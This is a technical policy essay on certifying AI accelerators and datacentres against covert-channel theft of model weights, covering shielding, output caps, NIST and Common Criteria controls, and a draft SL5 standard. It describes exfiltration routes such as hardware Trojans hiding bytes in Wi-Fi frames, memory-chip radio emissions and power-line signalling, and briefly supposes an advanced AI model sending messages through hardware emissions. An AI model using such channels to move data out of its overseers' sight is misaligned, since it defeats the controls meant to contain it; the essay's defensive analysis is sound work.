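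This comes closer to masking than an egress limit does, because the declared model now determines nearly everything in the answer. It also doesn't require knowing how a thief would encode the data. But the checking machine holds the weights too, so it also needs protection, and ideally its only output would be an alarm. An owner could save money by checking a random 1% of answers. That should catch someone who hides data in millions of answers, but it would have a 99% chance of missing a key hidden in a single one.

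### Keeping physical signals below the noise

Software cannot stop a signal that travels through air, metal or a power cable. An engineer can make the signal too faint to carry much, and the Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the limit:

C = B log2(1 + SNR)

C is the highest rate, in bits per second, at which anyone could send data reliably. B is the width of the frequency band in hertz, and SNR is the signal's power divided by the noise's power. Unlike Hu's measurement, C is an upper limit for every possible code, as long as the noise is random and the thief cannot predict it.

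Suppose an owner wants to hold a band 1 gigahertz wide to 1 kilobit per second. Dividing C by B gives

log2(1 + SNR) = 1,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 0.000001

SNR = 2^0.000001 − 1 ≈ 0.0000007.

The signal's power must therefore be no more than about 1/1,400,000 of the noise's, or 62 decibels below it. At such low levels the rate is almost proportional to the signal's power, so weakening the signal by another 10 decibels, a factor of ten, would reduce the limit to 100 bits per second.

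Governments have worked for decades to keep equipment from emitting readable signals, a field the US National Security Agency codenamed TEMPEST. In 1985 the researcher Wim van Eck showed publicly that someone outside a building could pick up stray radio waves from a computer screen inside and reconstruct the picture. Manufacturers now sell shielded enclosures and power filters built to the agency's specifications.

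MIRI's May 2026 survey, which works through the 1-gigahertz example, applies these techniques to AI datacentres. It reports that some existing enclosures weaken radio signals by 100 decibels at frequencies from 100 megahertz to 10 gigahertz. If the noise is the same inside and outside, a signal 38 decibels above the noise inside the enclosure would be 62 decibels below it outside.

Ordinary computer parts can produce signals strong enough to need such treatment. In one experiment that the survey cites, researchers used a computer's standard memory chips to send 100,000 bits per second by radio through 15 centimetres of concrete. A 1-millimetre steel sheet would absorb almost all of a signal at the frequency they used. However, an AI rack needs openings for air, cooling water, power and optical fibre, and each one can let some of the signal out. MIRI therefore proposes a cheaper metal enclosure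 around a group of eight racks, with cables and air passing through channels that bend at right angles.

Power cables are especially hard to filter. A filter can block high frequencies, but it has to let the mains current through, and commercial filters also pass signals at up to several kilohertz. MIRI calculates that an unfiltered 10-kilohertz band with a signal 100 times stronger than the noise would carry about 67 kilobits per second. The 64 power cables of an eight-rack group would together carry 4.3 megabits per second.

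The survey proposes that the defender add noise to the cables. This could reduce each cable's capacity for leaking data to tens of bits per second, though all 64 together would still carry a kilobit per second or more. The noise must be unpredictable to everyone except the defender, who can subtract it and check what remains for signals. The defender can also turn the noise off for less time than a sender needs to react. A sender's signal must then be strong enough to get through the noise but faint enough to escape the sensors.

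Other paths need simpler measures. Vibration can carry data through metal, so the racks stand apart on isolating mounts. Cooling water can carry sound and electrical signals, so MIRI suggests letting it fall through open air inside the enclosure to break the connection. Optical fibre could carry extra signals in the colour or timing of its light. A trusted converter at the boundary would turn the light into an electrical signal and send out fresh light.

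Shielding does not help with a drone or a camera that has to transmit, as in Barbaza and colleagues' Wi-Fi attack. An owner could instead put the radio on a separate chip from a different supplier, with no connection to the memory that holds the weights. This makes the device larger and more expensive, and the accelerator might still leak data through the messages it passes to the radio.

The survey estimates that the parts for a datacentre would cost $35,000 to $150,000 per eight-rack group, or 0.1–0.5% of the racks' price, and that the whole design would cost under 1% of the cluster's cost. Guards and inspections would be extra. Each inspection that takes apart a sample of ten racks could destroy tens of millions of dollars' worth of hardware.

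These figures are rough because they come from three weeks of research in published literature and nobody has built the design. MIRI could not determine what power filters would cost in mass production, although it expects them to be one of the largest expenses. It recommends that anyone considering the design first build a prototype and have experts attack it.

The target of a few kilobits per second is low enough to be useful to a weight owner. An eight-rack group contains 576 accelerators, so a total of 5 kilobits per second is about 9 bits per second for each. That is below the limit of 25 bits per second worked out earlier for a trillion-weight model on 10,000 chips, but still far too fast to protect an encryption key.

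The survey's confidence also depends on who the adversary is. It assumes an international agreement under which a datacentre's owner loses if inspectors catch it cheating once, so the owner may avoid a channel merely because a sensor might be monitoring it. A thief of weights isn't bound by the agreement and needs to succeed only once. If inspectors find a transmitter in one rack, the thief can try again with another. A weight owner would therefore have to rely mainly on the shielding, filters and noise, which limit the leak even if the risk of being caught doesn't deter the thief.

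## What would a certificate have to check, and would it be worth the cost?

Shielding, output checks and dedicated hardware can each slow a leak. A certificate would have to show that together they keep total leakage below the owner's limit, and that someone other than the seller has confirmed this. The American scheme that once required such evidence has lapsed, but current standards keep parts of it, mostly as options.

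### What current standards require

SP 800-53 is NIST's catalogue of security controls, written for US government systems and widely used elsewhere. According to CSF Tools' *SC-31*, an organisation that adopts control SC-31, "Covert Channel Analysis", must identify possible storage or timing channels in its system and estimate the maximum rate of each. Three optional enhancements require it to test some of the channels to see whether an attacker could exploit them, reduce their rates to a limit it chooses, and measure some of them in the system's working environment.

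NIST's baselines for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems all omit SC-31, the control for covert channel analysis, as do its baselines for privacy and industrial equipment. An organisation can therefore meet the high baseline without looking for covert channels. Yet NIST's guidance for SC-31 describes a situation much like that of an AI service. NIST considers the analysis meaningful when information might cross between security domains without permission, as in a system that holds export-controlled information and connects to outside networks.

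NIST is also preparing overlays, which adapt the catalogue to AI systems. Its *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026) assumes that an organisation already meets the moderate baseline, which omits SC-31, so an overlay would have to add the control explicitly. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, reviews the most widely used standards and recommends starting from the high baseline, which also omits SC-31.

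The think tank's main finding is that these standards suit ordinary datacentres but were not designed for training AI models. They rely on the operator inspecting traffic as it enters and leaves, but most traffic in a training cluster runs between accelerators, where there are no inspection points. The think tank also raises concerns about management controllers, firmware and the small number of hardware suppliers, which leaves buyers with little bargaining power. Outside classified sites, it adds, datacentre standards rarely recommend enough protection against emanations. NIST's own draft analysis of AI datacentres, by Guo and Tomlinson, covers some of the same issues but sets no requirements.

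### Covert channels in the Common Criteria

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating security products. According to Network Computing's *Certification Security Blanket*, older versions had seven assurance levels and required covert channel analysis from the fifth level up, with a deeper analysis at the sixth.

*High Assurance Evaluations* (Pulugurtha, 2008) describes preparing such an analysis for a firewall. Kemmerer's shared resource matrix worked well, leading the team to unused fields in network packets, the firewall's connection table and even its audit records. The rate formulas in the 1993 guide did not fit, because they include the time a computer takes to switch between two programs, which a message hidden in a packet does not require. The team had to write a separate formula for each channel, though it kept the guide's worst-case assumptions. An evaluator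 of accelerators would face the same problem, since hiding a message in a Wi-Fi signal has little in common with sending one by filling a disk.

Under the current version of Common Criteria (2022), a developer can choose among four requirements for "illicit information flows". The first limits named types of channel to a stated capacity. The second also eliminates some types, and the third, the strictest, allows no illicit flows. The fourth requires the product to monitor channels that exceed a stated capacity. A developer can also promise to clear memory before another program receives it, which would close the simplest channel between two tenants of an accelerator. atsec's *CC 2022 Transition* (2024) also lists an option for limiting emanations that could leak data.

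Under Common Criteria, the developer records the security requirements it has chosen in a document called the security target, and evaluators test the product against them. An accelerator could therefore be certified even if its maker had promised nothing about covert channels. A buyer would need to read the security target to find out which channels it covers and how much capacity it allows them.

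Evaluators also do their own search for weaknesses. The evaluation method, also published by Common Criteria (2022), treats covert channels as one way of bypassing a product's protections. In the most demanding search, the evaluators receive the design and implementation as well as the product, and must examine all of this evidence. They must document each test in enough detail for another team to repeat it.

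How hard evaluators search for weaknesses depends on the attacker they assume. They grade attackers by the time, skill, equipment, inside knowledge and access they need. The most demanding search covers attackers with "high" potential, but a note from FMV, the Swedish defence agency, shows that the scale also has a "beyond high" category. A product can pass with a weakness that only an attacker in that category could exploit. FMV adds that evaluators typically won't recognise weaknesses far above the grade they are testing. A state that can alter a chip at the foundry could well be a "beyond high" attacker.

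### A draft standard for the strongest attackers

The scale in RAND (2024) does include such states. It defines five security levels by the attackers a system should withstand, and measures relevant to covert channels appear mostly at the highest levels.

| Level | Attackers | Measures relevant to covert channels |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | None specifically |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | None specifically |
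| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Software interfaces that make the weights hard to copy |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on output, confidential computing, protection from the simplest emanations attacks |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Full network isolation, added noise and delays, constant answer times, formal verification of key hardware |

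In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve. A non-profit group has since begun to turn it into a standard. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published as version 0.1 in March, is an overlay on SP 800-53. Its threat model is an adversary equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The draft covers only measures that take years to arrange, such as those for buildings and chips.

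Its central idea is the weight enclave, a group of machines in a single building that hold the weights and have no connection to outside networks. Hardware limits how fast data can leave the enclave, so that stealing the weights would take too long even if nobody noticed. Larger transfers have to leave on encrypted disks. The machines sit in shielded racks that weaken radio signals between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz by 100 decibels, and no wireless device may enter the area. One reason for the shielding is that an advanced AI model might itself learn to send messages by varying the hardware's emissions, even if the chip were perfectly clean.

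Under the draft, owners would also test a sample of accelerators before accepting them. The tests check that the promised features work, for example that a chip rejects unsigned firmware and keeps the host computer out of its memory. They would not reveal an undocumented path for data. To find one, the draft relies on physical inspection with X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests, which are poor at detecting a few altered transistors.

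SC-31 is not among the draft's controls, though a later version could add it. Thiergart and colleagues also leave open how low the cap on outgoing data should be. One option is the earlier rule for setting limits. For a trillion 8-bit weights with a lifetime of one year, it would let the whole enclave send out about 250 kilobits, or roughly 8,000 tokens, per second. A public service on 10,000 accelerators might produce more than 1,000 times as much. The draft is designed mainly for a company that uses its best model internally to do AI research, and it assumes the outputs are much smaller than the weights.

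### A process for certifying an accelerator

None of these documents sets out a complete covert channel analysis for an AI accelerator. The process proposed below combines the steps of the 1993 guide with parts of the newer standards. No laboratory currently offers a certificate based on it.

| Step | Evidence | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the secrets and the adversary | Size, smallest useful part and lifetime of each secret; everyone who might send or receive | The owner has set a maximum rate for weights and a maximum message size for keys |
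| 2. Fix the boundary | A drawing of the chip, server or cluster, with every cable, pipe, radio and maintenance port that crosses its edge | An inspector finds no other crossing |
| 3. List the paths | A shared resource matrix built from circuit designs and firmware source code | A second team repeats part of the search and finds nothing new |
| 4. Find each path's maximum rate | A calculation, plus a test with a deliberate sender | The test never exceeds the calculated maximum |
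| 5. Add up the rates | A total across all paths and devices | The total is below the limit from step 1 |
| 6. Close, limit or monitor | New measurements after each change | The total is below the limit without counting on monitoring |
| 7. Test independently | Repeatable attacks by a team with full access to the design | The team finds no unlisted path and no rate above the stated maximum |
| 8. Inspect sampled hardware | Images of chips that the laboratory chose, compared with the layout | The laboratory can explain every difference, and the sample is large enough for the claim |
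| 9. Repeat after changes | A record of hardware revisions and firmware versions | The certificate lapses when either changes, until the laboratory repeats the affected steps |

In the first step, the owner also has to count the accelerator's identity key as a secret. Thiergart and colleagues want each chip to hold a permanent key that proves it is genuine. A thief who obtained that key could build a fake accelerator that passes attestation and wait for someone to send it the weights. This attack would be difficult inside an enclave with no outside connections, but much easier in a public cloud.

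The choice of boundary determines how much work the other steps require. If the boundary surrounds a single chip, the analyst has to study every shared circuit that touches the outside. If it surrounds a cluster used by one company, the analyst can ignore signals between the cluster's chips and concentrate on what crosses the boundary, but everyone who can enter has to be trustworthy because they are now inside it.

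A server built from certified chips would still need its own matrix. The Common Criteria have a procedure for combining certified products, in which the developer of one part lists every service it requests from the other. But two parts that exchange a covert signal do so through something neither requests as a service, so the list would omit it. Each chip's certificate would also have to state the chip's maximum leak rate, so that an owner could multiply it by the number of chips.

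Some paths will have a maximum leak rate that nobody can calculate, as the engineers who studied fuzzy time discovered. The certifier can then assume that everything crossing the path is stolen data. For example, a 256-bit sensor report sent once an hour cannot leak more than 256 bits an hour through its contents. Its timing could also leak data, so that needs a separate limit. Limits set this way are easy to check and cause few problems on low-bandwidth paths, but they would rule out a radio that streams video.

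Measurements in the working environment, as in SC-31's third enhancement, should not replace the calculation, because noise could make the rate look too low. They can still help catch a system that was installed differently from the one in the laboratory.

Step 6 allows monitoring but gives no credit for it, because an auditor can rarely tell a leak from ordinary work. Step 9 deals with a weakness in signed firmware. Even if a chip accepts only firmware signed by its manufacturer, the manufacturer or someone who has stolen its signing key could add a sender in a routine update. The owner should therefore have to approve each update as well.

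### A camera with a radio

For example, a factory camera might run a 22-megabyte image classifier and report over Wi-Fi. The owner wants to keep the model secret for a year, and the attacker can park outside but not get in. To keep the whole model from leaking in that time, a single camera must leak less than 5.6 bits per second. If 100 cameras hold the same model and could leak different parts, the limit falls to 0.056 bits per second for each.

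The camera would probably fail at the third step. If the accelerator and the radio are on one chip, the certifier needs the chip's design to confirm that no wire connects the weights to the transmitter, and a camera maker that buys the chip may not have that design.

It would certainly fail at the fifth. Barbaza and colleagues' Trojan hides one byte in each network frame, so it could leak up to 80 kilobits per second, about 14,000 times the limit for a single camera. To comply, the camera could send no more than 0.7 frames per second, including acknowledgements of the data it receives. That would leave about a kilobyte of useful data per second, enough for alarms but not for video. Even then, the certifier could not be sure that the camera stayed within the limit, because a better Trojan might hide more than one byte per frame.

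Redesigning the camera would work better than slowing it down. The accelerator could sit on its own chip and pass the radio chip a single 8-bit code, such as "person" or "fire", at a fixed moment each minute. If a simple circuit between the two chips enforced the code's size and timing, the accelerator could leak at most 0.13 bits per second through the radio. One camera would pass easily, but for all 100 to pass, each would have to wait more than two minutes between codes. The certifier would also need to check that the power cable and any indicator lights carried no signal, and that the radio chip could not pick up the accelerator's emanations.

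Hardware inspection is more practical here than for a datacentre chip. At the pace of the 28-nanometre test by Puschner and colleagues, imaging a chip of 10 square millimetres would take about 15 days. Ruling out a Trojan in 1% of the chips would take 299 inspections, or about 12 years of microscope time. A laboratory with a dozen microscopes could finish the work in about a year.

### A cluster of accelerators

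The second case is a model with a trillion 8-bit weights on 10,000 accelerators, again for one year, which gives a limit of 25 bits per second per chip. An owner who rented partitions of shared chips would exceed it immediately. Suppose instead that the owner has the whole cluster, draws the boundary around it, and builds the shielding that MIRI proposed.

The table compares a public service with an isolated cluster for internal use. The public service produces 1,000 tokens a second on each chip, and a trusted machine checks its answers as Rinberg and colleagues suggest, which leaves a thief 0.5% of the output to hide data in. Hardware caps how much the isolated cluster can send out, and the calculation assumes that all of that output could be stolen data. In both cases, the operator sees only an hourly signal of "normal" or "too hot".

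| Path | Public service, bits/s per chip | Isolated cluster, bits/s per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Answers and other network traffic | 160 | 16 |
| Physical signals through the shielding | 9 | 9 |
| Temperature signal | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |
| Total | 169 | 25 |
| Limit | 25 | 25 |

The public service fails. The isolated cluster narrowly passes, but only in theory, because nobody has built the shielding. Its cap allows about 5,000 tokens a second across the whole cluster, which may be enough for research staff who want summaries and results, but not for customers.

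The isolated cluster also fails if the thief can compress the weights to 1.15 bits each. The limit then drops to 3.6 bits per second, which the physical signals alone exceed. The cluster would pass again with a tighter cap on the network and another 10 decibels of protection on every physical path, which would cut the physical signals to about 0.9 bits per second.

These totals cover only step 5, and the cluster would fail several other steps today. Most of NVIDIA's firmware is closed, so a certifier could not complete the matrix for the chip, although this matters less when the boundary is the wall of the building. Imaging the sample of 294 chips described earlier would take about a thousand years of microscope time and destroy about $16 million of hardware at the prices MIRI assumes. A certificate for the cluster would therefore have to treat every chip as a possible sender and depend entirely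 on the boundary. It could not cover a long-lived key inside the boundary.

### Who could issue the certificate?

According to the guidance for SC-31, developers are best placed to find possible covert channels. They have the designs and know the shortcuts in them. But a chip maker has a commercial reason to find few channels, and in some of the scenarios it is also the suspect. Its analysis is useful evidence, but somebody else has to check it.

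Under the draft SL5 standard, the owner's chief security officer or site security manager can approve a facility. The owner has a strong interest in keeping its weights secret, but also an interest in opening the facility on time. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether private self-certification gives meaningful assurance.

An independent laboratory supervised by a national body, as in the Common Criteria, would be more convincing. The Common Criteria's evaluation method lets each national scheme decide how to check a laboratory's competence, how to protect the developer's secrets and what to do with the evidence afterwards. Because chip designs are valuable, a maker might let evaluators read them only on its own premises. That would be acceptable if the evaluators could choose which files to open and bring their own tools.

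A certificate from one country may not be accepted in another, particularly at the higher levels. *Technical Analysis of Available Assurance Techniques*, from the EU-funded project EURO-MILS, examines the conditions for recognising certificates from levels 5 to 7 across borders. Recognition is harder between rival countries. It is difficult to imagine China accepting an American laboratory's verdict on the H20, or NVIDIA giving the chip's layout to a Chinese laboratory.

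Putting the boundary around the cluster avoids much of this problem. A buyer who distrusts the chips can surround them with shielding, output caps and network devices from its own suppliers, and a local laboratory can certify those parts without seeing the chip's design. Thiergart and colleagues similarly require traffic between sites to pass through two encryption devices from different makers. A boundary around the cluster protects the buyer's weights, but the chips could still contain a kill switch, so it would not have settled the whole H20 dispute.

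### Are there easier ways to steal weights?

The main objection to such a certificate is that most thieves would not use a covert channel. RAND groups 38 attack methods into nine categories, and only a few involve side channels, emanations or tampering with hardware. The others include unpatched software, stolen passwords, forgotten copies of the weights, bribery, extortion and armed break-ins. One attack uses a $180 USB cable that gives the attacker full remote control of a device.

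RAND's researchers consulted more than 30 experts, who generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk. Their views varied relatively little on ordinary hacking but widely on side-channel attacks. RAND's eight urgent recommendations include keeping the weights on fewer systems, giving fewer people access and starting insider-threat programmes, but not covert channel analysis. RAND also advises organisations to implement one security level well before spending heavily on the next.

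Newer evidence mostly supports the objection. According to Faisal's December 2026 report, OpenAI and Anthropic are at SL3 or below, and the GPUBreach attack needed neither a covert channel nor an altered chip. If attackers can get in by those routes, they have little reason to plant a circuit at a foundry and wait months for the data.

The case for starting now is that hardware takes a long time to build. A chip maker has to design security features before it finalises the chip, and a datacentre is hard to shield after construction. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, which means placing requirements with suppliers years earlier. RAND makes a similar exception to its own advice for organisations that have to climb several levels within a few years. Its researchers also warn that public cases understate what states can do, because national security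 experts told them that most such attacks never become public. The strongest attackers will turn to the remaining routes as owners close the easier ones.

This reply is persuasive for some steps and weak for others. Before signing a contract, an owner has to negotiate any access to the chip's design, right to choose chips for inspection and veto over firmware updates. Shielding belongs in the plans for a new building, and MIRI estimates its cost at less than 1% of the cluster's, which is modest if the estimate is right. A full matrix and large-scale imaging can wait, because an owner can commission them later and the methods may improve.

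A hardware cap on output deserves priority because it limits what a bribed employee or a network intruder can send out, as well as a hidden circuit, so it is useful even if covert channels are rare. RAND found that experts disagreed strongly about such caps. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others called them ineffective and very disruptive. The two clusters above suggest that both groups could be right about different systems. A cap tight enough to protect a trillion weights is practical for an isolated research cluster but would shut down a popular public service.

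For a company still below SL3, destroying $16 million of accelerators to look for Trojans would be a poor use of money. The same sum would pay for many of the ordinary measures that RAND considers urgent. A government that expects to be targeted by a top-priority foreign operation might reasonably decide otherwise, if it has already dealt with the risks from passwords, copies of the weights and staff.
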